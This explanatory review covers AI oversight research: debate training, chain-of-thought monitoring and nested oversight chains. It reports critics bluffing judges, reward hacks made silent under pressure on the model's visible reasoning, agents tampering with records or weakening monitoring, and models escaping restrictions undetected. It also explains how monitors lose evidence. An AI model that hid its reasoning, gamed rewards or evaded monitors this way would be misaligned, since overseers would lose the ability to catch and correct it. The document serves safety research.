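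Kenton and colleagues defend this outcome in their own method by arguing that developers will deploy only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They accept that the critic may lie, and compare it to a highly motivated defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. A solver that has to survive unfair attacks may learn to write clearer and more careful solutions. Rejecting a correct answer also seems less dangerous than rewarding a wrong one.

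That argument holds only while the judge still favours correct solutions. If the critic can make the judge reject everything equally, the solver stops learning, and if the attacks work better on correct solutions than on wrong ones, training lowers accuracy. The collapse in the runs without word limits shows that a dominant critic can do more than slow learning. On tasks with no answer key, developers would see the solver's reward falling but could not easily tell whether its answers were getting worse or the critic was getting better at deceiving the judge.

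Sharing weights is a further problem because the model that developers deploy as a solver has also received thousands of rewards for bluffing as a critic. Kenton and colleagues want accurate rewards mainly because a model rewarded for circumventing its instructions in training may come to behave that way in general. The same concern applies to a model rewarded for false accusations, and neither experiment tested whether this behavior spreads to the solver's other work. Separate weights would keep the roles apart but would take twice the memory.

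A judge that no longer recognizes correct answers under debate is also of little use for other tasks in that setting, such as deciding which answers to release. The rise in accuracy is therefore good evidence that the solver got better at these problems, but weak evidence that the whole system is safe.

It might help if developers penalized the critic heavily when the solver shows that a critique is baseless, or had both sides submit their final statements at the same time so that neither gets the last word. It is unclear whether these rule changes would make the game sound or just move the exploitation somewhere harder to see.

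### Does the critic have to learn?

Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic has to train alongside the solver, though developers might prefer to freeze it if training teaches it to bluff. In preliminary runs, using a frozen critic from outside the training worked no better than using the judge alone, and sometimes worked worse. The researchers also tried giving the judge two solutions to compare instead of a critique, but the solver exploited this setup faster than the ordinary one.

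Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2026 using best-of-n instead of training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker judge, usually Qwen3.6-35B, read a critique and then estimated the probability that the solution was correct. The researchers could strengthen either the solutions or the critiques by selecting more strictly from that pool.

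Suppose that one solution gets scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 after three different critiques, and that another gets 0.6, 0.55 and 0.5. The first solution wins on average, 0.6 to 0.55, but the second wins, 0.5 to 0.1, when each faces its strongest critique. A stronger critic helps if the 0.1 comes from a real error that only one critique found, and does harm if it comes from a false criticism that convinced the judge.

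On ten programming questions, when solutions were selected by the judge's score alone, stricter selection lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critique reversed this effect. Selecting the strongest critique instead of an ordinary one made no significant difference on the programming questions, grid puzzles or formal proofs. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming questions and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs.

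Results on individual questions differed from the averages. On five of the ten programming questions, stronger critics helped because they found a specific input on which the program failed. On another, even the strongest critique contained no such input, and selecting for persuasiveness made the result worse. In a follow-up, averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a great deal, while picking the most damaging critique mostly did not. Several independent readings of a solution seem to have been more useful than one very aggressive reading.

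The main set had only 28 questions, all difficult for the solver, though another 30 chosen more randomly gave broadly similar results. Generating a full set of solutions, critiques and rebuttals cost about $500 per question. With so few questions, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from a stronger critic.

The two findings may be compatible, because best-of-n applies far less optimization pressure than training does. Selecting the best of 20 solutions moves the policy by about 2 nats at most, and an exploit found on one question does not carry over to the next. A solver in training can learn a trick that gets past a frozen critic and use it on every problem, because the critic's weaknesses are fixed. A frozen critic may still be sufficient for filtering a handful of answers.

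### Turning up the agent's strength

With language models, it is hard to vary one side's ability without changing anything else, so an image experiment from August 2026 used agents whose strength the researchers could set directly. It builds on Irving and colleagues' test, in which a classifier had to recognize a digit from a few pixels. In the new experiment, the judge was a small network that saw 4 of an image's 36 squares. An agent that saw the whole image named a class, such as "7", and chose squares to support it. In the debate version, an opponent chose two of the four squares.

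The agent ranked its options by the judge's resulting score and picked at random from the top k. With k = 1 it always played the best move against this judge, and with the largest k it chose squares at random. Even the weakest agent gave sensible answers, because it named the class the judge favoured on average over all possible selections of squares.

The researchers first used a frozen judge that had trained on randomly chosen squares. On all six versions of the image data, an agent without an opponent became less accurate as it got stronger, losing 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points. There are 58,905 ways to choose 4 squares out of 36, and the strongest agent could search them all for an unusual one that made the judge confident in a wrong class. With an opponent, accuracy stayed roughly flat and ended between 4.0 points below and 1.8 points above the weakest agent's level. At the highest agent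 strength, debate was 4.8 to 22.9 points more accurate than a single agent.

This is the clearest evidence that an opponent can protect a judge that falls further behind, but the protection was limited. Debate never beat the weakest agent by more than 2.9 points at any strength, and it stayed far below the accuracy of a network that saw the whole image. The opponent mainly prevented the agent from assembling a highly unusual selection, and did little to help the judge use what the stronger players could see.

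### Training the judge on the game

The researchers then trained new judges on the game itself. After each play, the judge learned the true class and adjusted its weights, so any trick that had just worked became less likely to work again. In the version where the judge could see the agent's answer, and the opponent did nothing but attack it, the agent named the right class this often:

| Game | Handwritten digits | Clothing, with simple cues removed |
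|---|---|---|
| No opponent | 94.4% | 75.5% |
| Debate, two turns | 93.4% | 75.4% |
| Debate, four turns | 88.9% | 65.5% |

Debate's advantage had disappeared, and using other rules for the opponent made no meaningful difference. These judges had learned to accept the agent's answer almost every time. Accuracy still stayed high because the judges could catch enough lies that telling the truth was usually the agent's best option.

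The agent's performance depends heavily on what the judge is trained on. In one variant, the judge learned to predict only whether the agent's answer was right, and the agent's accuracy dropped to chance in ten of thirteen runs, even though the judge's training loss kept falling. When nearly every answer is wrong, a judge can predict accurately by expecting wrong answers, which gives the agent no incentive to answer correctly.

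For language models, the comparison suggests that an opponent is most valuable when the judge cannot be updated. Retraining the judge worked just as well here, but it required the correct class of every image, and no such labels exist for a difficult proof or a research plan. Relatedly, Kenton and colleagues expect debate to scale better than retraining the evaluator because the judge's help comes from the policy and should improve as the policy does. The four-square image game also differs greatly from a debate in words, where an argument can do some of the judge's reasoning for it.

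As early as 2023, Anthropic described a framework in which the debaters and the judge would learn together. A debate could end undecided if neither debater made a complete case.

### A failed attempt with language models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained both players in a game that Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed. In this game, a prover splits a claim into subclaims and an estimator gives each one a probability. Both players started as Llama models with 1 billion parameters and debated questions about long stories.

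Larger commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, decided which subclaims were true. The estimator updated at every iteration to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). The prover updated every fifth iteration and received a higher reward when it exposed bad estimates and when its subclaims led to correct answers.

Neither side learned much in up to 100 iterations. The estimator's accuracy wavered around 0.6 without a clear upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its KL divergence from the starting model stayed almost flat, so the prover had barely changed. Runs with 3 and 8 billion parameters also showed no steady progress. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly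 everything a probability close to 50%. An estimator that always answers 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 however the debate goes.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the game's theoretical incentives and what reinforcement learning can find. The theorem does assume an estimator without specifying how training would produce it. But they also list small models, shallow debates and noisy rewards as likely causes, and their experiment cannot separate these from a flaw in the game, which requires models that can split a claim into relevant parts.

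The experiment also provides little evidence about weak judges, because the models that made the final decisions were far more capable than the debaters. It did not measure whether provers hid errors. Guan and Hou recommend training the estimator alone on a cleaned set of subclaims, and training the prover against it only once the estimator's probabilities are reliable. They would then update the estimator many times for each update of the prover.

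## Monitors that watch a faster-improving agent

Debate training uses the judge's verdict as a reward, so the debaters can learn from every mistake the judge makes. A monitor only has to flag or block what looks wrong, so its verdict can be kept out of training. An agent (a model that works through a task in many steps by running commands or using tools) then has no direct way to learn the monitor's weak spots during training, which removes the usual cause of overoptimization.

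The agent can still outgrow its monitor. If developers train it further on ordinary work or replace it with a newer model, it can start doing things the monitor can't follow. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models before release, describes the typical arrangement as one frontier agent watching another. But a monitor has to read everything the agent does, so developers can save money by using a smaller or older model as the monitor.

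### Why a weaker model can watch a stronger one

A monitor can read the agent's actions, its final outputs, and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while planning. Suppose an agent deletes a test file from a software project. The file may have been out of date, or the agent may have wanted to hide a failure. A monitor that sees only the deletion has to understand the project about as well as the agent does to tell which. If the agent has written "these tests fail, so I'll remove them" in its chain of thought, a much weaker model can tell that it was hiding a failure.

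Agents write out their working because a model can only do so much computation in a single step, as Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* On a harder problem, the model writes down an intermediate result, reads it back, and continues from there. The text is therefore part of the computation, and a model that left out all of its working would fail at the task.

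This protects the monitor only when the misbehaviour takes a lot of thought. An agent can delete a file without planning it in writing. The protection also shrinks as models learn to do more in each step, which is why Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called it a "new and fragile opportunity" in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*.

### Measuring monitorability

AISI defines monitorability as how well monitors can catch a particular AI system. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it more broadly as how well people can tell what a system is doing from any available evidence. Under either definition, a monitorability score depends on the monitor as well as the agent.

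To test a monitor directly, researchers need runs in which they already know whether the agent did what the monitor is meant to detect. They show the monitor part of each run and compare its verdicts with the known answers. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), for example, tests monitors that see only the chain of thought and monitors that see all the messages.

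A monitor's score has to count false alarms as well as catches. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of harmful runs and flags 1% of harmless ones, and one run in a thousand is harmful. In 100,000 runs, it catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones but also flags 999 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are real. Developers can't make such a monitor much more sensitive without getting too many false alarms.

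A moderate loss of evidence can greatly reduce the share of harmful runs a monitor catches when its false-alarm rate is kept low. Suppose the monitor gives each run a suspicion score, and the scores of harmless and harmful runs follow bell curves of the same width. If the curves' centres are three standard deviations apart, a monitor that flags 1% of harmless runs catches 75% of harmful ones. It catches 37% when the centres are two standard deviations apart, and 9% when they are one apart.

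*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that doesn't require the agent to misbehave. A language model rates whether a person could follow the agent's reasoning (legibility) and whether the reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same output (coverage). The frontier models of the time scored highly on both measures when working on difficult benchmarks. But an agent could write a clear and complete derivation of an answer and leave out why it preferred that answer. Emmons and colleagues say their method complements, rather than replaces, tests against deliberately evasive models.

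Two indirect measures, both of which have been rising, are easier to track across many models. One is how hard a problem the model can solve without writing any reasoning, which shows how much reasoning it could leave out. The other is how well it can follow instructions about its reasoning, which shows how much it could control what it writes there.

### Solving harder problems without visible working

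In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traced these two measures through the stages of building a model. Jeffrey Wang and colleagues found that the ability to reason without writing improves as the base model's perplexity falls. The base model is the model after pretraining, when it has only learned to predict text. Its perplexity is

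exp( − average of log p(next token) ),

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and one that manages 1/7 has a perplexity of 7.

Pretraining lowers perplexity, so if the finding holds, developers unintentionally make their models harder to monitor just by improving them in the ordinary way. In a follow-up, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects more evidence for the link and asks all frontier labs to publish their own figures. The correlation can't show whether the change is caused by better prediction itself or by something that comes with it, such as a larger network. The difference may not matter much to a developer who scales everything up together.

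Wang and colleagues found that some architectural changes have the same effect. The looped transformer, one design that worries researchers, passes its internal state through the same layers several times before it writes the next token. A 24-layer network that loops four times does 96 layers' worth of computation per token, none of it in words. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly works this way.

The study of looped models tested two open Ouro models on eight tasks, comparing four loops with eight. Changes in monitorability did not correlate significantly with changes in reasoning length (correlation of 0.25 across 32 comparisons), though with so few comparisons the study could have missed a modest relationship. Still, on most tasks the amount of text hardly changed with the number of loops, so a steady word count doesn't show that the text reveals as much as before.

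*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes AISI tests of unreleased models that indicate the size of the trend. Without writing down its working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model AISI had tested before managed problems of about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, and a jump by one model, which may owe a lot to its architecture, is weak evidence for a steady rate of change. Mathematics is also a different skill from planning to deceive someone, although a good deal of ordinary misconduct takes less than 40 minutes of thought.

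OpenAI's own tests of its Astra model also showed a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability, according to the model card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra scored below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths, so shorter outputs alone don't explain its lower score. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's post, says that some of the properties monitors rely on are weakening faster than AISI expected in May.

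### Choosing what to write

A model that still needs to write out its reasoning might learn to omit the incriminating parts, though this looked unlikely in March 2026. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task paired a benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to avoid certain keywords or write only in lowercase. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Their reasoning often mentioned that they were breaking the instruction, but they continued to break it.

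Larger models did somewhat better, though the effect tapered off. Longer reasoning and further reinforcement learning both made control worse. In one open model with 7 billion parameters, training on mathematics cut the score by more than a factor of ten.

By November, Wang and colleagues had found that, in contrast to the earlier result, reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its reasoning, as can training on text written by other models. Both results may be right. Training on mathematics alone doesn't reward a model for following instructions about style, while training on a broader mixture of tasks might, but neither source settles the matter. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) adds that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had stronger control than any current model, which nobody knew because the test didn't exist when the model was released.

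AISI also found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but they still struggled to do so when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. These models were following explicit instructions, and AISI has no figures on how often models leave content out unprompted.

Some agents react to a monitor even when it was never used to train them. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told that a monitor was watching, according to 凤凰网. In 96% of runs of one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A monitor that scores well in tests may therefore do better or worse in real use, depending on what the agent believes about its situation.

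Monitors that see only actions are also falling behind the agents they watch. In simulated tests, AISI told models to break out of weak restrictions. Excluding runs in which a model refused, one recent model escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models.

### When the monitor's verdict becomes a reward

Penalizing an agent whenever a monitor finds a plan to cheat in its reasoning can teach the agent to hide the plan. Suppose honest work on a hard task earns an average reward of 0.5, cheating earns 1, and the developer sets the penalty at 1. Cheating openly then earns 0, so the agent gets the most reward by cheating without mentioning it in its reasoning, which still earns 1.

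In a group of four attempts, two are honest and get a reward of 0.5 each, one cheats openly and gets 0, and one cheats silently and gets 1. The honest attempts then have an advantage of zero, the open cheat has −1.41 and the silent cheat has +1.41, so the update makes open cheating less likely and silent cheating more likely. The update can't reinforce silent cheating if the agent never tries it, which is likely when the cheat is too complicated to carry out without written reasoning. That obstacle disappears as the agent gets better at reasoning without writing.

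Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that optimizing the chain of thought could make it less faithful. Google later measured the effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng quotes the results from the safety card of Gemini 4 Argon, a model from autumn 2026. During training that put pressure on the model's visible thoughts, solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while words about hacking became 61% less common. The share of hacks that were silent rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

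If the 26% rise is a fair guide to the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126. Silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while openly acknowledged ones fell only from 89 to 80. A developer who counted only acknowledged hacks would have seen a 10% drop, even though the total rose by 26%.

In a comparable run without visible thoughts, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This comparison is the most useful part of the evidence because it makes the pressure on the reasoning the likely cause. However, Google did not design the runs for this purpose, and one small run is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a full-sized run.

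### Keeping the monitor out of training

The simplest response is never to reward or penalize the agent's reasoning. OpenAI has committed to putting no direct optimization pressure on its frontier reasoning models' chains of thought. When a monitor finds cheating, developers can still fix the flaw that let it earn reward. For example, if an agent passes its tests by editing them, developers can make the test files read-only. The agent then gains nothing by trying to edit them, whether or not its reasoning mentions the plan.

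This is hard to keep up because developers also use monitors to decide which model to release. Suppose they have ten candidates, of which four behave well, five cheat and say so, and one cheats without saying so. The monitor rejects the five that say so. This lowers the share of cheats from 60% to 20%, but the same monitor cannot find the one that remains. If the developers respond to each alarm by adjusting the training and testing again, they are optimizing against the monitor by hand. This is far slower than reinforcement learning, and there is no reward curve to show that it is happening.

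Another proposal is to train the reasoning for openness without involving a monitor at all. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this by mutual information, which one can write as

the average of log( p(output, given task and reasoning) / p(output, given task alone) ).

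Suppose an agent is equally likely to give a safe or an unsafe response to a request. If the agent's reasoning lets a reader predict which one with calibrated 90% confidence, it carries about 0.37 nats of information about the response, out of a possible 0.69. Reasoning that reads the same whichever response follows carries no information about it.

The researchers tested this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. Training to shorten the reasoning had caused the problem in one model, training against a monitor in another, and fine-tuning on synthetic documents in the third. All three became easier to monitor. In models with undamaged reasoning, the extra stage helped monitors predict unsafe responses.

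The method needs no labels, so there is no particular monitor for the agent to learn to fool. But it puts optimization pressure on the reasoning, which a strict reading of OpenAI's commitment would forbid. Reasoning can also predict an output perfectly without giving the real motive. For example, "I will delete the file because it is out of date" predicts the deletion as well as admitting the real motive would.

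### Does a better monitor restore the balance?

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) suggests why upgrading a monitor may not be enough when the agent improves faster than the monitor does. It treats monitoring as a sequence of five conditions that must all hold. One condition is that the monitor catches the harm, and an upgrade can help if the monitor was too weak to do so. An upgrade doesn't help if an earlier condition fails, for instance because the evidence never appeared in the text the monitor reads.

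Google's figures allow a rough estimate of the limit for a monitor that reads only the reasoning. Suppose that silent hacks leave text that looks just like honest work. At the start of that training run, a mediocre monitor that caught 80% of the acknowledged hacks would have caught 71% of all hacks (0.8 × 88.8%). By the end, even a flawless monitor could catch only about 64%, so upgrading from the mediocre monitor to a flawless one would not have stopped the overall catch rate from falling. The assumption is pessimistic, since a better monitor may pick up hints that Google's measurement missed.

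The upgraded monitor can also read the agent's actions, where its ability matters more. It might recognize from the code alone that a program only appears to solve the problem. But to do that it has to understand the work, which puts it in the same position as a judge grading a stronger policy's solutions. Written reasoning was valuable because the monitor could read it instead of having to evaluate a stronger agent's work. Developers could also look for signs of trouble in the agent's internal activations, which OpenAI mentions as another possible way to monitor it.

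For now, monitors can still learn a lot from reading agents' reasoning. OpenAI reported that some of its agents had tried to tamper with their own records and weaken monitoring, but their reasoning was transparent in those cases, and the independent evaluator METR found no evidence that any had successfully falsified their reasoning. AISI considers monitoring most useful where misconduct is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. It sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own.

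Developers could try to slow an agent's gains in control over its reasoning by choosing a smaller agent and letting it reason for longer, since OpenAI's March results associated both with less control. Computation per token is roughly proportional to a model's size, so an agent with 100 billion parameters can write 20,000 tokens with the same computation that one with 400 billion uses to write 5,000. The monitor, however, has to read four times as much. If it also has 100 billion parameters, its computation rises from a quarter of the agent's to the same amount as the agent's, and the total goes up by 60%. The cost would probably rise by less, because models process text more cheaply than they write it. Four times the reasoning also may not make up for a quarter of the size, especially on the most difficult tasks.

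## Chains of overseers, each checking a stronger model

A monitor slightly weaker than its agent can still catch a good deal, but a far weaker one may catch very little. One proposal is therefore to cross a large capability gap in small steps. Developers start with a model they trust and have it check a somewhat stronger one. If the stronger model passes, it becomes the next overseer and checks an even stronger model. Researchers call this nested scalable oversight, or bootstrapping.

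The idea matters in practice because frontier models already help develop their successors, as Anthropic noted in April 2026. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical plan, in which each generation of automated researchers gathers the evidence that the next one is safe. The hope is that if neighbouring generations are close in ability, the current model will be able to do the work needed to align the next.

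### Two ratings for each model

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to calculate how often such a chain would work. They had 14 language models play games in which an overseer tries to catch or contain an opponent, and fitted Elo ratings to the results. Each model got two ratings per game, one as the overseer and one as the overseen model, because a model that is good at spotting lies may not be equally good at telling them. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

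They expected skill at a game to depend on general ability g in three phases:

- below a threshold g₁, the rating is flat at E₁;
- between g₁ and g₂, it rises in a straight line, E₁ + α(g − g₁);
- above g₂, it is flat again at E₂.

Extra general ability doesn't help a player who is far too weak at a game or who already plays it perfectly. For example, a slightly brighter toddler still loses every game of chess, and two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, however intelligent they are. Between these extremes, the slope α measures how many points of skill at the game a model gains for each point of general ability.

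The researchers tested this shape on a simple counting game. Two players take turns raising a count by one to four, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by starting with 1 and then bringing the count to 6, 11, 16 and 21. The models wrote programs to play the game, and their ratings showed all three phases, levelling off once the programs found the winning strategy. The weaker models' ratings fit the shape less closely.

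### Which side gains more from general ability

In Mafia, five villagers try to vote out one hidden opponent, who eliminates a villager each night. Both sides played better as their general ability increased, but the villagers, who are the overseers, improved faster.

The judge is the overseer in Debate, and judges improved with general ability on three of the four question sets. The debaters' rating stayed flat, as expected if better arguments for the true answer and better arguments for the false one roughly cancel out.

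Wargames is a role-played story in which one model tries to escape its developers' control and another tries to stop it. Greater general ability again helped the overseers more than the overseen models, which improved slowly or hardly at all.

The exception was Backdoor Code, a game in which one model hides a flaw in a program and the overseer looks for it. Overseers started well ahead, but stronger overseers did only slightly better, while stronger overseen models did much better. The overseen models improved because more of their altered programs worked. The programs that worked were no more likely to get past the overseer.

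Overseers therefore gained more in three games out of four, but other researchers found the opposite in a game much like Mafia. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) ran 2,054 games of *Among Us*, in which crew members try to identify the impostors among them, and rated 18 models separately for each role. Frontier reasoning models were much better impostors than the other models, but no better at detecting impostors than smaller models and models without reasoning training. Engels and colleagues tested no reasoning models, so the slopes they measured may not apply to such models.

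Results differed again when Mirakhor (2026) measured deception directly in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*. The study covered more than 8,700 plays of the same game and asked 21 models, at fixed points in each discussion, what they believed. Among open models, larger ones were better at detection but no better at deception. Ratings based on wins correlated strongly with skill at detection (0.81) but only weakly with skill at deception (0.22). An impostor's rating correlated more strongly with how well it survived (0.47).

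A high rating as an impostor may therefore come from something other than persuasive lying, such as staying alive on the spaceship map. That skill may have no counterpart in real oversight, so a rating that predicts who wins the game may not predict what would happen outside it. It remains unclear which side benefits more as models improve, and the answer may depend on the task and on how developers trained the models.

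### How the chances multiply

A chain succeeds only if every step does, so Engels and colleagues calculate its chance of success by multiplying together each overseer's chance of winning. G is the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final model, and D is the final model's lead over that overseer in the game's own ratings. Developers divide G into n equal steps.

Suppose both slopes are 1, so that a point of general ability adds a point of skill for either side. Set the first overseer's rating at zero and number the steps from j = 0. By step j, the overseer is jG/n points above where the chain began. The model it checks has a rating of D − G + (j + 1)G/n, which reaches D at the last step. Subtracting the overseer's rating gives the overseen model's lead:

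D − G + G/n.

The j has cancelled out, so every step is equally hard. D − G is the lead that the overseen side would have if both players had the same general ability, and it shows which side the game favours. G/n is the extra lead from the size of the step. By the Elo formula, the whole chain succeeds with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400))^n.

With a general gap of 400 points, this gives:

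| Steps | One step, D = 0 | Whole chain, D = 0 | One step, D = 600 | Whole chain, D = 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.09 | under 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.15 | under 0.001 |

With D = 0, the game favours overseers by 400 points at equal ability. Adding one intermediate model helps, because two fairly easy checks are more likely to both succeed than one hard check is to succeed. With four steps, each check is easier still, but there are four chances to fail. With D = 600, the game favours the overseen side by 200 points. The overseer then wins less than a quarter of the time at each step, however small the steps are, so adding steps makes the chain less likely to succeed.

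Small steps don't help in an even game either. If D is also 400, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps succeed 6% of the time. Engels and colleagues proved that a single step is always best in this case. Smaller steps reduce the overseer's disadvantage, but they still give it at most a 50% chance at each step. A chain only helps in a game that overseers would usually win against an equally capable model.

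If the game favours overseers very strongly, the best number of steps approaches G × ln(10)/400, or about one step for every 174 points of the gap in general ability. For a gap of 1,500 points, the best number would be about nine.

When the two sides gain skill at different rates, the steps in a chain have different odds of success. Suppose overseers start with a 400-point lead in skill, but gain only one point for each point of general ability while the overseen side gains two. A direct check of a model 400 points ahead in general ability succeeds 9% of the time, and adding one intermediate model raises this to 12%. If the final model is only 100 points ahead, the direct check is better, at 76% compared with 69%. If it is 800 points ahead, both methods succeed about 0.1% of the time, with the direct check slightly better. Engels and colleagues found this pattern in Backdoor Code, where two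 steps were best only over a middle range of gaps.

### Estimates for a gap of 400 points

The researchers then used the slopes and starting levels from their four games to estimate the success of the best possible chain across a gap of 400 points.

| Game | Estimated success of the chain |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

A judge that picks between two answers at random is right 50% of the time, so Debate's 51.7% is only about 3% of the way from chance to perfect judging. The other games' figures are much lower, but a player who acts at random almost never wins those games.

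A chain also helps little in Debate. If the debaters' rating stays flat as their general ability rises, the weakest debaters in the chain are as hard to judge as the strongest. The first step is then no easier than judging the final model directly, and each later step adds another chance of failure.

In Mafia and Wargames, the slopes favour the overseer, but the chains still fail more than six times out of seven because the overseers start too far behind for a steep slope to make up the difference. Engels and colleagues therefore recommend designing oversight tasks that favour the overseer from the start and in which its gains in ability count for more than its opponent's.

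The models' Arena ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, a spread of 274 points, so the estimates for a 400-point gap require extending the fitted lines beyond the data. They also assume that no curve levels off, although the three-phase model predicts that all of them eventually will. Success rates fall as the gap widens, and Engels and colleagues report that they are nearly zero at gaps of around 1,000 points. Debate should be an exception, since guessing keeps its success rate near 50%.

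Even a much better chain would fall short of the standards for other dangerous technologies. US nuclear regulators aim for less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. For a five-step chain to fail no more than once in 10,000 attempts, each step could fail only about once in 50,000. By the Elo formula, the overseer would need a lead of nearly 1,900 points at every step. Developers would have to repeat the process as they built new models, and a chain that works 90% of the time would probably fail at least once in seven repetitions.

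### When one error leads to another

Multiplying the chances assumes that the result of one step doesn't affect the next. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may depend on one another, which could either compound errors or reduce them.

Suppose each of five steps works 90% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chain works 59% of the time. If they fail only because of a blind spot that all the models share, they succeed or fail together, and the chain works 90% of the time. Multiplying the steps' success rates can therefore underestimate the chain's reliability when the models share a weakness.

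Errors can also build up along the chain. An overseer might catch everything serious but leave its successor with a small flaw that makes it a slightly worse overseer. If the chance of success fell by ten percentage points at each step, from 90% at the first to 50% at the fifth, the whole chain would succeed only about 15% of the time.

There is some evidence that errors lead to further errors within a single agent's work. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) cites experiments in which models reused an early false claim as a premise for further false ones. In another experiment, adding wrong steps to a model's context made its later steps less accurate, regardless of model size, except in variants that reasoned before answering. The paper proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that each incident raises the rate of later ones. This evidence concerns agents reading their own mistakes,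 not one generation of models training the next, so the size of any such effect in a chain is unknown.

Dependence increases the risk more within a single step, where developers combine several pieces of evidence that a model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten research papers, written by the current model, that all suggest its successor is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). Suppose each paper has a 30% chance of missing a scheming model. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 6 in a million. If they all rest on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 30% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten miss it is 30%.

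Bowkis and colleagues expect AI researchers to make more of these shared errors than human researchers do, because copies of a model have the same weights and training data. Training on human approval also removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Some of the remaining mistakes may be unlike any a person would make. For instance, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested for scheming.

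The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats any failed step as the end of the chain. Developers who notice that a check has failed can retrain the model and try again. The danger comes from failures that look like successes. In most fields later research would expose these, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers can't rely on this in alignment, because they might deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

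### Ratings from chat and opponents playing a part

Chatbot Arena measures which answers people like, and Engels and colleagues call it an imperfect measure of general ability. The larger problem is that general ability may not predict skill at oversight. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) tested ten models in a simplified version of Mafia. A detective knows who the mafia member is and says so, the mafia member denies it, and a villager has to decide whom to believe. Larger models had no consistent advantage. As the villager, the small Grok 3 Mini was right 85.7% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4, a frontier model at the time, was right 50.6% of the time, about chance. Developers who ordered a chain by general ability could replace a good overseer with a worse one.

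Costa and Vicente also found that a difference between two ratings was not enough to describe the game. If p is the mafia member's chance of winning, their 14,000 games fit

log(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d),

where m is the mafia member's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at revealing the truth, and v is how strongly the villager responds to the difference. Suppose the liar is the better speaker, with m − d = 1. The liar then wins 62% of the time against a villager with v = 0.5 and 88% against one with v = 2. If the detective is better by the same amount, those figures become 38% and 12%. A more responsive overseer is therefore an advantage only when the honest side makes the better case. An Elo rating can't represent this, because a higher-rated overseer always does better.

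The opponents in all these games were also ordinary models told to play a role. A model that had acquired a hidden goal in training might behave differently, so Engels and colleagues suggest training models to act as adversaries instead. They could not do this because many of their models were proprietary. Anthropic has since built a test along these lines called AuditBench, released in March 2026. It contains 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalties, which they do not admit to when asked.

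### Whether a checked model makes a trustworthy overseer

In the calculation, a model that loses to its overseer becomes a fully reliable overseer itself. Real checks offer much weaker assurance. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent succeeded 42% of the time at uncovering a goal that a model had been trained to keep secret. Another agent, which questions models in hundreds of parallel conversations, found seven of ten implanted behaviours.

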